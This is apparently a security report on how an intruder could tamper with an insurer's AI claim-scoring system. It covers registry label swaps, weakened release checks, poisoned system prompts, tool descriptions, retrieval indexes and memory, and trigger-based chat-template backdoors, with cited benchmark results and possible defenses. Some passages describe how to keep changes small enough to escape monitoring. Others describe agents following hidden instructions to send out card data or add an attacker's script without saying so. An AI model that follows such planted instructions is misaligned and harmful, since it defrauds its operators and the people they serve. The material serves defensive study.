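Microsoft's and Wiz's reports don't describe any intruder changing a stored system prompt, a chat template or the routing between models. This fits the motives described in the reports, since intruders can make money from stolen keys and computing power without knowing anything about the victim's business. But it is weak evidence that tampering doesn't happen, because a decoy has no customers to deceive, and someone who wanted to influence an insurer's payments would have little reason to attack a decoy.

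### From access to effect

The table shows what an intruder could change at the insurer with each kind of access. Its entries are based on how the components work, not on reported attacks.

| Access gained | What the intruder can change | Effect on the application | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry account that can move labels | The "production" label | Another model version scores every claim | Until staff move the label back and the scoring machine reloads the model |
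| Write access to model storage | Model files, chat template | The model or its input changes under the same version number | Until staff restore clean files and reload them |
| Editing rights in the workflow builder | Steps, tool calls, the 0.7 threshold | Fewer suspicious claims reach an investigator | Until staff restore the workflow, since a restart loads the altered one |
| Gateway master key or database login | Model routes, list of tool servers | Requests go to a different model or server | Through restarts, if the gateway keeps these settings in its database |
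| Ability to run code on the gateway | Requests and answers passing through | A score changes on its way back to the workflow | Until a restart, or longer if the intruder alters the start-up files |
| Write access to the prompt store | System prompt | The model gets different instructions, within about a minute under the default cache setting | Until staff restore the earlier prompt |
| Write access to the retrieval index | Stored passages | The model sees invented precedents or misses real ones | Until staff rebuild the index from clean documents |
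| Control of the tool server | Tool descriptions, results | The model chooses a different tool or relies on a false result | Until staff restore the server and the application reloads its tools |
| Editing rights in the training pipeline | Test data, release threshold | A weaker model can enter production | For every release until staff restore the check, and afterwards for models already released |

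Restarting a server removes only the changes in its memory. Most of the changes in the table are stored in files or databases, so the application loads them again when it starts.

### Moving the "production" label

Suppose version 7 of the insurer's fraud model is in production and version 6 is still in the registry. An intruder with a data scientist's login could move the "production" label from version 7 to version 6 without uploading anything or changing the application's code, which requests whichever version has that label. The change takes effect when the scoring machine next looks up the label, which may not be until it restarts.

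Suppose 50 of the 1,000 daily claims are fraudulent. Version 7 scores 45 of them above 0.7. Staff trained version 6 before a new kind of invoice fraud appeared, so it catches only 30. Switching from version 7 to version 6 would let through 15 more fraudulent claims a day, or 105 a week.

If each version also wrongly flags 19 honest claims a day, investigators would receive 49 claims a day instead of 64, which a manager might mistake for a quiet week. The number would fall further if version 6 generally gave lower scores, because staff chose the 0.7 threshold to suit version 7.

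An intruder who had copied both models could privately test a false claim on each version, then move the label only if version 6 approved the payment.

A provenance signature, which cryptographically verifies who produced a file and that it hasn't changed, wouldn't reveal the switch, because the insurer produced version 6 and its signature is valid. To detect it, the insurer would also need a trusted record of which version should be in production.

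### Lowering the release threshold

The second change affects the test a new model has to pass. Before version 8 can receive the "production" label, an automated check runs it on 500 past claims that investigators confirmed as fraudulent. Version 8 has to score at least 450 of them (90%) above 0.7. An intruder who can edit the training pipeline could lower the requirement to 400 (80%).

The altered check has no effect at first, because version 7 is still scoring claims. Then staff train version 8, which catches 420 of the 500 test claims (84%). It would have failed the original check, but it passes the altered one and goes into production. If it performs equally well on new claims, it will catch 42 of the 50 fraudulent claims each day. That is three fewer than version 7 catches, or about 90 fewer over a 30-day month.

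This attack is slower and less certain than moving the label. The intruder has to wait for a weak model, and if version 8 had caught 92% of the test claims, lowering the threshold would have made no difference. But the attack is harder to undo. The release record shows that the model passed its test, and restoring the 90% requirement doesn't remove version 8. Staff would have to retest every model released since the change.

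An intruder with a narrower aim might not need to change the threshold. Suppose version 8 would normally catch 460 of the 500 test claims (92%), including all five from one garage. If the intruder alters the model to miss every fraudulent claim from that garage, it catches 455 (91%) and still passes the original check. Separate results for each garage would show the five misses, but only if the test data included claims from that garage.

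## Altered system prompts, tool descriptions and retrieved documents

Suppose a garage sends the insurer an invoice with a hand-corrected date. The system prompt lists changed dates as a warning sign, so the model scores the claim at 0.8 and an investigator calls the garage. An intruder could change that result without altering the claim. They could add a sentence to the system prompt saying that this garage often corrects its dates. They could write a new tool description that presents payment as the normal next step after an invoice arrives. They could also add invented past claims to the retrieval index in which investigators accepted corrected dates.

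In the formula y = f(T(s, d, r, x)), these are changes to s, d and r, so the model works normally but interprets an honest claim using false instructions or false facts. (An altered chat template can insert instructions too, while the prompt store still shows the correct text.)

The system prompt and tool descriptions apply to every claim. Retrieved passages rank lower and affect only the claims for which the index returns them, but they may be the model's only source for the information they contain, such as how the insurer decided a similar case last year.

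### System prompt poisoning

Guo and Cai (2025), in *System Prompt Poisoning*, define the attack as a change to the system prompt that changes the model's answers. If s′ is the altered prompt, their condition is

f(T(s′, d, r, x)) ≠ f(T(s, d, r, x))

This condition is weak because the two outputs only need to differ. If the insurer's staff correct a spelling mistake in the prompt and the model then words its explanation differently, the edit counts as poisoning. Models also usually generate text with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce two different answers to the same claim. The insurer could more usefully test whether scores move in an attacker's favor, over enough claims to rule out chance.

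Guo and Cai describe four ways to poison a prompt. In the insurer's case, they would work roughly as follows:

1. The attacker states the change directly, for example as a rule that lowers every fraud score.
2. The attacker adds false examples, such as past claims with scores that are too low. Each claim goes to the model in a separate call, so the model sees the same examples every time and copies the pattern.
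3. The attacker adds false examples to an assistant that holds longer conversations. The model's earlier answers remain part of its input, so each score that is too low becomes another example for the next claim.
4. The attacker adds examples that include flawed reasoning, perhaps one that treats a missing receipt as unimportant. The model copies the reasoning as well as the score, so its explanation seems to support the wrong result.

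Only the first of these puts an explicit instruction into the prompt. An employee reviewing one of the others could spot the problem only if they knew how the past claims were actually decided.

An October 2025 revision of the paper, which adds Li as an author, describes three strategies instead of four and reports their effect on accuracy. The tests used GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and tasks that included MATH (competition mathematics problems) and HumanEval (short programming problems). In one case, accuracy fell from 93.2% to 0.8%.

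That drop is better read as the model following its instructions than as a collapse in its ability. The direct strategy adds an instruction opposite to the original, so a model that follows it perfectly will get almost everything wrong. A model that was merely confused would still have solved many of the easier problems. The figure therefore shows how reliably the model follows its system prompt, and is weaker evidence of how well an attacker could make a small, specific change.

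The effect also lasted for 500 turns of conversation, although Kariyappa and Suh found that Gemma 4 31B stopped following its system prompt after eight harmless exchanges. In their test, the user openly asked for something the system prompt had forbidden. A customer who files a claim doesn't know what the altered prompt contains and has no reason to ask for anything that conflicts with it.

### Changing the answer to one question only

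An assistant that gets 99% of its answers wrong won't stay in use for long, so a careful attacker would want wrong answers to a few chosen questions and normal answers to the rest. Pham and Le (2025) study this kind of attack in *PARASITE* and define it more strictly than Guo and Cai. A prompt succeeds only if it makes the model answer a target question incorrectly while still answering a set of unrelated questions correctly.

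They wrote a program that searched for such prompts for about $2 per target. It could send questions to the model but had no access to its weights. They then tested each prompt on 100 new wordings of the target question and 1,000 unrelated questions. The table compares the results with those for an ordinary handwritten prompt. The scores measure how much the wording of an answer overlaps with the correct one, from 0 to 100.

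| Model | Target question: handwritten prompt | Target question: poisoned prompt | Other questions: handwritten prompt | Other questions: poisoned prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 54.0 | 33.4 | 73.1 | 63.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 96.5 | 32.7 | 85.0 | 66.8 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 100.0 | 28.2 | 52.1 | 44.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 95.5 | 34.9 | 56.7 | 50.3 |

The attack worked well on three of the four models, lowering the score for the target question by at least 60 points. Llama 2 7B often answered that question wrongly even with the handwritten prompt, so its score had less room to fall. The score for unrelated questions fell by 6 to 18 points. Pham and Le call this damage minimal, but that understates it, because a company that regularly tested its assistant would probably notice the larger drops. They suggest that the loss is partly unavoidable, because changing what a model says about one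 subject also affects what it says about related ones.

Pham and Le assume that the attacker publishes a prompt on a public marketplace and needs strangers to find it harmless, so the prompt can't openly mention its target. An intruder in the insurer's prompt store has an easier task. If nobody rereads the stored prompt, the intruder could simply add a rule that names the garage. Such a rule might also do less damage to other answers, though Pham and Le didn't test this.

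These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and there seem to be no published tests of how system prompt poisoning affects the accuracy of 2026 models. Newer models are unlikely to be safer, because training them to prioritize the system prompt also trains them to prioritize a poisoned one.

### What a lower score does to the insurer

Suppose an intruder adds an instruction to the insurer's system prompt that lowers every fraud score by 0.2. If scores are normally spread evenly from 0 to 1, 300 of the 1,000 daily claims would normally score above 0.7 and go to an investigator. If the model applies the reduction exactly, only the 100 claims that would have scored above 0.9 still reach an investigator. The other 200 do not, and the assistant can pay the small ones on its own.

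Only claims with an original score between 0.7 and 0.9 are affected, so the result depends on how many fall in that range. Real fraud scores probably aren't spread evenly, because most claims are honest. In the earlier example, version 7 of the model sent only 64 claims a day to investigators. If 40 of those scored between 0.7 and 0.9, the same instruction would reduce the daily total to 24. A real model would also apply the reduction unevenly, lowering some scores by more than 0.2 and others by less.

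None of this produces an error in the logs, because no component fails. The prompt store returns a valid prompt, the model returns a number between 0 and 1, and the workflow correctly compares it with 0.7. If the log store keeps full messages, every record will contain the altered instruction, but an employee would have to know the original prompt to notice the change. Test questions with known scores could reveal the shift.

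A manager would probably notice a fall from 300 referrals to 100. An intruder who wanted to help a single garage could avoid detection by lowering only that garage's scores. If the garage accounts for 10 claims a day, its referrals would fall from three to one, and the insurer's total from 300 to 298. The total would typically vary by about 14 from day to day anyway, so a drop of two would not stand out.

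### Tool descriptions that contain instructions

In April 2025, Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* warned that a tool description could contain instructions unrelated to using the tool, and called this tool poisoning. The model reads the full description, but the user often doesn't see it. The report named Anthropic, OpenAI, Zapier and the code editor Cursor among the affected providers and applications. According to PolicyLayer, a security vendor, Invariant Labs demonstrated the problem with a tool that appeared to add numbers but led the assistant to disclose a private login key.

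Legitimate tools need instructions in their descriptions, so a model can't ignore them all. The description of the insurer's payment tool might tell the model to look up the policy limit before making a payment. The model has to follow that instruction, which has the same form as one an intruder might add.

*Weighing the Envelope* (2026) lists two further forms of the attack that Invariant Labs identified. One is tool shadowing, in which one tool's description changes how the model uses another. The model reads all the descriptions together, so d in the formula is the combined text from every connected server. Even if the insurer's payment server were completely secure, a description from the car-parts lookup server could still contain instructions that change how the model uses it.

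The other form, called a rug pull, changes a description after a user has approved the tool:

1. The insurer's staff connect the car parts server, read its harmless description and approve it.
2. Later, someone who controls the server changes the description.
3. The server notifies the application that its list of tools has changed, which MCP allows so that developers can add or improve tools.
4. The application fetches the new list and passes it to the model. Unless it asks for approval again, the staff never see the new text.

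As with MLflow's webhooks, the approved item can change before the system uses it. Ten days after the first report, Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025) announced a scanner for both poisoned descriptions and rug pulls.

The model may not question the change either. *When the Manual Lies* (2026), a benchmark of poisoned descriptions, found that agents were less likely to question an instruction from a familiar tool than one from a newly added tool. An attacker who takes over a tool server the company already uses may therefore have an advantage over one who publishes a new server.

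A poisoned tool description also lasts longer than a malicious message in a single conversation. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (Han, 2026) notes that the description returns in every later session that uses the server. In its experiments, models recognized malicious content much more often when the application labeled the source as untrusted. But a company would have little reason to put that label on its own system prompt or on a tool server run by its own staff.

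### How often models follow poisoned descriptions

In several benchmarks, models often followed poisoned tool descriptions. *Weighing the Envelope* cites MCPTox, which used 1,348 malicious test cases based on 45 real MCP servers and 353 real tools. The 20 agent setups tested were generally vulnerable, and more capable models were often easier to exploit.

*When the Manual Lies* reports the same pattern and offers an explanation. A model that carefully follows detailed instructions will also follow malicious ones, and GPT-4o did so in nearly every case. Qwen3 32B, a smaller model, sometimes avoided harm only because it couldn't complete all the steps the attack required, a protection that would disappear as soon as the model improved.

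But GPT-4o was two years old when this benchmark appeared, and a more capable model may be better at spotting manipulation. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) tested this by comparing older models with newer ones, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. It measured how often a model called a malicious tool across four tasks. The table shows the results for the five of its eight attacks whose success depended on the wording of the tool's description.

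| Attack that relied on wording | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 72% | 78% | 75% | 38% | 62% |
| Second | 72% | 35% | 0% | 0% | 72% |
| Third | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fourth | 75% | 55% | 30% | 50% | 12% |
| Fifth | 45% | 18% | 25% | 0% | 32% |
| Average | 53% | 37% | 26% | 18% | 36% |

The newer models were less vulnerable on average, but GPT-5.4 was slightly more vulnerable than GPT-4o to the first attack, and Claude Opus 4.6 was more vulnerable than its predecessor to the fourth. The wording of the description mattered even more than the model's age, since one description fooled GPT-5.4 in 78% of trials and another never did. An intruder who can keep editing a description could try several versions, so the average probably understates the risk they pose.

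Better judgment about wording also didn't help against two other attacks, which relied on the malicious tool's presence rather than a persuasive description. The newer models called the tool in 94% and 100% of those trials on average. A model that has learned to distrust suspicious text may still call a harmful tool whose description looks ordinary.

### Planting a document and writing to the index

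A retrieval index can return false information even if no intruder has broken into it. If the insurer indexes repair guides from public websites, anyone who can edit one of those sites can add a false passage. An intruder with write access to the index has much more control, as the table shows. The table's entries are inferred from how retrieval works rather than from a measured comparison.

| | Planting a public document | Writing to the index |
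|---|---|---|
| Adding passages | Only if the insurer imports the document | Directly, in any number |
| Changing or deleting honest passages | No | Yes |
| Seeing what else the index contains | Usually not | Often, if the same login can also read it |
| Getting a false passage to the model | It has to match the claim better than most honest passages | The intruder can also remove the passages it competes with |
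| Evidence left behind | The document, at its public address or in the insurer's archive | Possibly none in the archive, which still holds the honest originals |

Even the weaker attack often works. In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) took 100 questions from each of three public collections and kept only those that the system answered correctly before the attack. For each remaining question, they planted one document of at most 100 words that supported a particular wrong answer. The retrieval system then gave the model the five passages that best matched the question, which could still include up to four genuine passages.

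The study compared five kinds of planted document on eight models. The table shows the most effective kind for each of four models, with the share of questions for which the model's reply contained the wrong answer.

| Model | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO | What the strongest document did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 89% | 94% | 86% | Named the correct answer and rejected it |
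| GPT-5.2 | 92% | 99% | 91% | Pushed the wrong answer directly, like an instruction |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 91% | 69% | Presented the correct answer as out of date |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 60% | 49% | 48% | Rejected the correct answer or called it out of date, depending on the collection |

When a document simply asserted a wrong answer, GPT-5.5 repeated it for 30% to 46% of questions, but it was much more likely to accept a claim that the facts had changed. Companies use retrieval partly because policies and prices change after a model's training, so they need a model that accepts updates. At the insurer, a false notice that the company had relaxed its rule on corrected dates would look like a normal policy update.

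These percentages may be somewhat too high. Zhurekbay and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the wrong answer appeared anywhere in the reply, so a reply that mentioned the wrong answer only to reject it would count as a success. The attacker also knew each question in advance, whereas a fraudster can't predict the exact wording of future claims and would have to write a passage that matched many of them.

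The same model can also behave very differently across tests. GPT-5-mini answered 84% to 90% of questions wrongly when Zhurekbay and colleagues used the strongest document against it. In *Needle-in-RAG* (2026), GPT-5-mini mostly declined to answer when its retrieved passages contained false information, while open-weight models such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 often repeated the false information. The two experiments used different attacks and counted success differently, so neither result is a fixed property of the model. Declining to answer can also cause harm. If the insurer's assistant stopped scoring claims whenever it found a suspicious passage, an intruder could plant such passages to send every claim to a human and overwhelm the investigators.

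### Why write access weakens the defenses

Zhurekbay and colleagues also tested five defenses that operate after a false document has entered the index. Three greatly reduced the attacks on GPT-5.2, but the defenses' success depended on conditions that an intruder with write access could change.

One defense, AstuteRAG, prompts the model to compare the retrieved passages with what it learned in training. This reduced the success rate of the strongest attack on GPT-5.2 from 91–99% to 7–9%, but did almost nothing for DeepSeek V4 Flash. The test questions were about public facts, such as the number of episodes in a television series, which may have been in the training data. The insurer's past claims and internal rules were not, so the defense would probably work much less well for them.

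Another defense, RobustRAG, divides the passages into groups, gets an answer from each group and takes a majority vote. This reduced the success rate of the strongest attack on GPT-5.2 to between 12% and 36%. The method assumes that most of the passages have not been tampered with. If each of five passages has one vote, a single planted document is outvoted, but an intruder who can replace three of the five controls the result.

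InstructRAG instructs the model to be skeptical of what it retrieves. It lowered the success rate of the strongest attack on GPT-5.2 to between 14% and 23%, but on Mistral 7B it barely reduced that of the attack that named and rejected the correct answer. Because this defense is text in the prompt, an intruder who can edit the prompt as well as the index could delete it.

None of these experiments measured what happens when an attacker can also delete accurate passages. Deletion would probably raise the success rate, because fewer retrieved facts would contradict the false one. The increase may be small when the model can answer from its own knowledge, but for a question about the insurer's own records, the model has only the retrieved passages to go on.

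### When retrieved text leads to an action

If a model has tools, a false passage can lead it to take harmful actions as well as change its answers. In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) gave agents access to a retrieval store and a command line, then placed malicious instructions in one of the stored documents. The agent retrieved that document while working on a harmless request from the user. Of the 18 models they tested, 15 (83.3%) could be led to install malware this way, though this figure doesn't measure how often individual attempts succeeded. The models date from July 2025, and newer ones may resist such obvious instructions more often.

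The insurer's assistant has a payment tool but no command line. An intruder could insert a passage that describes a past claim as approved and payable, which would blend in with the real passages and not look like an attack. The model could then call the payment tool as it was designed to.

Some assistants also store notes from earlier conversations and retrieve them later, which creates a similar risk. Chu cites an experiment called MINJA in which an attacker with no write access added false memories just by sending the assistant ordinary queries, succeeding in 98.2% of attempts. *MemoryDojo* (2026) tested several memory systems with GPT-5.6 Luna and found that poisoned memories influenced all of them to some extent. One system, Mem0, stored the planted text in only 60.75% of attempts, possibly because it uses a model to summarize each conversation and loses some details. Adding the false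 memory halfway through a series of tasks generally reduced its influence but did not remove it.

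## Altered chat templates

An intruder can add an instruction to T, the chat template that combines the system prompt, tool descriptions and retrieved documents into the text the model reads. Those inputs stay unchanged, so the insurer's staff won't find the instruction in the prompt store, the index or the claim.

### What a chat template does

The chat template marks which parts of the text come from the system, the user and the model. It has to use the markers the model was trained on, because the wrong ones make the model give worse answers or none at all.

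The template runs on every call because the application has to resend the whole conversation each time. If the insurer's assistant scores 1,000 claims a day, the template runs at least 1,000 times a day.

Most templates are written in Jinja2, a small programming language for producing text. It supports conditions and loops, which models need. For example, a template may add tool descriptions only if the application has supplied tools.

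Many models that people run on their own machines come as GGUF files. The format is popular for quantized models, whose weights are stored less precisely to save memory. A GGUF file contains the weights and a list of settings, including the chat template, which is stored as ordinary text. The inference engine, the program that runs the model, normally uses this template without user confirmation. Anyone can use standard tools to replace the template without changing the weights.

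Model developers usually publish full-size weights, and other people make the GGUF versions. A company that downloads a GGUF version therefore often trusts a stranger as well as the developer. In April 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories.

### An instruction that appears only with a trigger

In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) examined what a malicious distributor could do with a chat template. In their scenario, the attacker downloads a genuine model, edits its template and uploads the result to a public site. The attacker can't change the weights, the training data or the victim's servers, and doesn't have to do anything after the victim downloads the file. The victim is a developer who assumes the template is the original.

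The altered template T′ looks for a trigger τ in the user's latest message. If it finds τ, it places a hidden instruction π ahead of the operator's system prompt. In the notation used earlier:

T′(s, d, r, x) = T(π + s, d, r, x) if x contains τ

T′(s, d, r, x) = T(s, d, r, x) if it does not

The change adds fewer than ten lines to a template that may have hundreds. The attacker picks a trigger that the intended victims will produce on their own, such as a common phrase in requests for code.

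At the insurer, τ could be the name of one garage and π an instruction to score its claims low. If 10 of the 1,000 daily claims come from that garage, the model receives exactly the same text as before for the other 990, so no test on those can reveal the change. If staff checked 100 claims at random, there would be a 37% chance that none came from the garage.

### Tests on 18 models

Fogel and colleagues tried this on 18 open-weight models from seven families, with between 1 billion and 70 billion or so parameters. They asked each model 500 factual questions under four conditions:

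- the original template without the trigger
- the original template with the trigger
- the altered template without the trigger
- the altered template with the trigger

The two middle conditions rule out other explanations. Accuracy would also fall with the original template if the trigger phrase alone confused the models, and it would fall without the trigger if the altered template were broken.

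Mean accuracy was 0.896 with the original template and no trigger. Using only the trigger or only the altered template changed accuracy by an average of 0.017 at most. With both, mean accuracy fell to 0.148, as the models followed the hidden instruction to make plausible errors. For example, one model correctly said without the trigger that Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become a priest, but with the trigger it said a doctor.

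In a separate test, the hidden instruction was to include a link chosen by the attacker. No model included the link without the trigger. The table shows the results of both tests for five of the models.

| Model | Correct answers, original template | Correct answers, altered template with trigger | Included the visible link when triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 97.2% | 0.2% | 100% |
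| Llama 3.2 1B | 71.8% | 19.2% | 39% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 92.2% | 9.8% | 100% |
| Qwen3 8B | 92.8% | 29.6% | 100% |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.0% | 67.6% | 100% |
| Mean of all 18 | 89.6% | 14.8% | 91% |

Qwen3 4B included the link every time, so the altered template evidently worked on it, even though its answers alone suggest that it resisted the attack. The model was just less compliant or less capable when instructed to give wrong answers. An intruder who got a poor result with one instruction could try another.

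Fogel and colleagues argue that models which follow instructions better are easier to exploit in this way. Their results partly support this. Within a single generation, the largest model was usually the most affected, but both Qwen3 models gave more correct answers than the older Qwen 2.5 models. They also cite scores on SORRY-Bench as support, an odd choice because it tests whether models refuse unsafe requests. They acknowledge that they haven't shown a causal link. All 18 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact percentages may not hold for newer ones.

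Three of the models gave similar results on four inference engines (llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang), because all four apply the template before the model starts. The attack depends on the engine using the template in the file. Fogel (2025), in *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*, notes that engines often have built-in templates for simple models. Models that call tools or process images usually need a custom template, which makes them a better target.

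A separate study, *BadTemplate* (2026), tested the same weakness on six open and three closed models and found that exploiting it was more effective than earlier prompt-based attacks.

### Tests on agents

Fogel and colleagues also tested three models as agents on two existing benchmarks, because wrong actions do more damage than wrong answers. AgentDojo gives an agent a user's task in banking, office work, Slack or travel, and checks whether it also carries out an attacker's task. Agent Security Bench (ASB) gives an agent some legitimate tools and one malicious tool, and the attack succeeds if the agent uses the malicious one. Each figure in the table is the attack success rate over 567 pairs of tasks in AgentDojo or about 400 trials in ASB.

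| Model | AgentDojo, altered template with trigger | ASB, original template | ASB, altered template without trigger | ASB, altered template with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 8B | 60.9% | 1.7% | 3.5% | 83.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 68.9% | 17.2% | 15.0% | 33.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 19.2% | 6.2% | 7.0% | 15.8% |

(For Mistral 8B, the figure with the original template comes from only 121 trials.)

In AgentDojo, the attack succeeded in at most 0.8% of trials without the trigger. The background rate is higher in ASB because GPT-OSS 20B often picked the malicious tool even when its template was unaltered, so the altered template accounts for only about half of that model's 33.5%.

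Qwen3 8B was much harder to hijack in AgentDojo, which Fogel and colleagues attribute to its lengthy reasoning before acting. In about 46% of the failed attacks, the model considered only the user's task and not the hidden instruction. In another 28%, it ran out of space before it finished reasoning, and in 15% it miscopied the attacker's account number. They conclude that the lower hijacking rate is an accident of how the model works and not a safety feature.

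That is fair for the last two causes. If all the attempts that failed for those reasons had succeeded, the rate would have been about 54%, close to the 60.9% for Mistral 8B. But a model that ignores the hidden instruction in nearly half of the failed attacks gives its operator some protection, whatever the reason. The comparison is also uneven, because the other two models received an instruction with the details of the tool call already filled in. Fogel and colleagues expect the same wording to close much of the gap for Qwen3 8B, but they didn't report testing it.

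The researchers also tried the attack on two widely used agent programs. In the first test, a web-browsing agent bought two items from a mock shop. The trigger was wording on the checkout page, so the user didn't have to type anything unusual. In all four triggered trials, the agent sent the fake customer's card details to the researchers' server, then completed the purchase normally. In three trials that never reached the checkout, it sent nothing.

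In the second, a coding agent built a web application. When the developer asked for a release-ready version, the agent added a reference to the attacker's script without mentioning it. There were five trials with the trigger and five without.

These cases show that the attack can work in real software, but there are too few trials to estimate precisely how often it does. Four successes in four trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as 51%, and five in five with a rate as low as 57%, using the method that Fogel and colleagues apply to their other confidence intervals.

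### Why filters and sandboxes miss it

An input filter can't catch the hidden instruction because it examines the claim before the template adds it. The logs may also miss the instruction. If the insurer's gateway records the messages it forwards, and the machine that runs the model applies the template later, the logs contain only the correct system prompt and an honest claim. To find the instruction, staff would need a copy of the final text that the model received. An output filter could catch a link to an unknown site, but a manipulated score of 0.2 looks the same as a legitimate one.

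Defenses against prompt injection don't help much, because the hidden instruction is in the system message rather than in a document or tool result. AgentDojo's defense, which marks outside data so that the model can tell it apart from instructions, made no measurable difference. On Mistral 8B, two ASB defenses reduced the attack's success rate from 83.0% to only 82.0% and 78.7%.

The remaining ASB defense, which adds a warning to the prompt, reduced the attack success rate for Mistral 8B to 36.2%, but it also reduced the agent's success at legitimate tasks to zero. Fogel and colleagues explain that the warning made the model less likely to follow any instructions. With this defense, the insurer's assistant would be unable to process claims and would still do what the attacker wanted in more than a third of attacks.

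Sandboxing a chat template does not prevent it from changing the prompt. In 2024, a flaw in the library llama-cpp-python (CVE-2024-34359) let a malicious template run programs on the host, much as a malicious model file can. The developers fixed it by running templates in a sandbox that limits what they can do. A template altered only to add a sentence to the prompt stays within those limits, so a fully patched engine will still run it.

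Some security guidance doesn't distinguish between templates that contain malicious code and templates that contain hidden instructions. *PAIT GGUF 101*, Palo Alto Networks' scanner rule for GGUF templates, advises developers to render the template in a sandbox and says that any security problem would raise an error there. The sandbox does raise an error when code tries to escape it, but not when the template contains a hidden instruction.

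Hugging Face's scanners had the same gap. Fogel and colleagues uploaded several altered models, recorded one completed scan that raised no warning, and then removed the files. The scanners check for known malware and unsafe code, and the template contained neither.

### Malicious templates found on Hugging Face

Early in 2026, nobody seemed to be using the technique. In *Trust at Inference Time*, Hodgkinson collected settings from about 156,000 GGUF models for the software company Splunk and found no malicious template. He grouped the templates, which left roughly 50 worth inspecting. Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 distinct templates a few months later, so his grouping may have hidden a rare malicious one.

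*Canary*, a self-published audit with no named author, covered 185,000 models and flagged 24 templates. Twenty contained code meant to run on the host, and the other four changed the model's behavior without running code. One of those four comes from a repository with "test" in its name and may be someone's experiment. *Canary* claims to have no false positives but also describes its findings as prompts for review, so all 24 are best treated as unconfirmed.

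Clear cases appeared in November 2026. A security researcher, Düzgün, scanned 3.27 million repositories and found five with malicious templates, published by two accounts. According to the Russian report *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), two of the models began every reply with a command that would start a password-stealing program hidden in the model file. Chatting with these models did no harm unless the user ran the command. The other three targeted agents with command-line access and told them to download and run a script. Nobody has established what that script did or whether any agent followed the instructions.

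黃 (2026), in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, adds that the instructions to agents appeared only when the conversation contained certain words, as in the rule that Fogel and colleagues tested. The five repositories had 2,807 downloads by the time Hugging Face removed them on November 29. That figure overstates how many people received a malicious template. HeadTopics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告* (2026) dates the first model to November 14 and the change to its template to November 26, so anyone who downloaded it in between and never updated it would still have the earlier template.

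Because of the delay, a company that inspected the template on November 20 would have found nothing wrong, then received the altered version with the next update.

### Checking a template before use

A template is readable text, which makes it much easier to check than a model's weights. Fogel and colleagues propose two methods.

The simpler one is to extract the template from the downloaded file and compare it with the template that the model's developer published. They released a tool that does this and lists every added or removed line. An added condition that checks for a garage's name would stand out. The comparison has to use the downloaded file itself. When Fogel examined Hugging Face's page in 2025, it showed only the template of the first GGUF file in a repository, so an attacker could put a clean file first and an altered one after it.

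The method raises false alarms because companies customize templates to add their own instructions or safety rules, and people who convert models adjust templates for particular engines. Hodgkinson found that such mismatches were generally harmless. Fogel and colleagues therefore consider the method impractical at scale.

This objection is stronger for a public site than for a single company. The insurer runs one model, so it would have only one list of differences to explain. If its staff customized the template, they should know which lines they added. *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* (Fogel, 2026) therefore advises companies to make the comparison before they put a model into production.

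Even on Hugging Face, reviewing every chat template may take less work than it seems. In April 2026, its 1.8 million GGUF files used only 3,130 distinct templates. At ten minutes each, one person could read them all in about 520 hours. Attackers could make this harder by uploading thousands of slightly different templates, but a sudden surge of near-copies would itself be suspicious.

The other method is to scan templates for a pattern. An altered template typically loops through the messages, checks the user's text for a specific phrase, and adds a system instruction if the phrase appears. Each step has legitimate uses, but the combination is unusual. Fogel and colleagues say a scanner looking for this combination would have flagged both of their altered files, but this is weak evidence because they designed the files. They also give no false alarm rate for ordinary templates.

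An attacker who expects such a scan can also write the logic in a form the scanner doesn't recognize, without changing how the template behaves. Comparing the template with the original is harder to evade, because added lines show up even if they are disguised.

Newer scanners may do better. In November 2026, Fogel and Hofman presented one that combines fixed rules with a classifier trained on a large collection of templates. OWASP's summary of their talk (2026) gives no accuracy figures. They have also proposed a way to sign the template as a separate component, so users could verify where it came from.

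Banning conditions in templates would stop the attack, but it would also break tool calling and other functions that depend on them.

### The same change inside a company's registry

Fogel and colleagues studied files from public sites and did not examine intrusions into a company's own systems. They do mention private registries as a route, since staff may import an altered model or an employee may tamper with one already there. The rest of this account is an inference from how the components work.

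An intruder with write access to the insurer's model storage could replace the template without changing the weights or the version number, and wouldn't have to persuade anyone to download anything. They might also be able to read the insurer's real prompts and claims, and so choose a trigger that matches only one garage.

Models in the Safetensors format usually keep the template in a separate settings file next to the weights. 黃 cites a warning from the company Spectrum Security that an attacker could alter this file in the same way as the template in a GGUF file. A check that covered only the weights would miss the change.

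Comparing templates would be harder here than for a downloaded model. The insurer fine-tuned its own version, so no outside publisher has a copy of the exact template. If the insurer kept the base model's template during fine-tuning, that template is a reasonable starting point. Otherwise, the insurer needs its own record of the approved text, stored where the intruder can't edit it.

### How Hugging Face and LM Studio responded

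Pillar Security, Fogel's employer, reported the problem to Hugging Face on June 6, 2025. A week later, Hugging Face replied that the problem concerned how its site displays templates and was not a vulnerability. It planned no immediate change but said it would consider the issue in future designs. LM Studio's developer, whose program runs models on a personal computer, replied on the day it received the report, saying that users are responsible for choosing models they trust.

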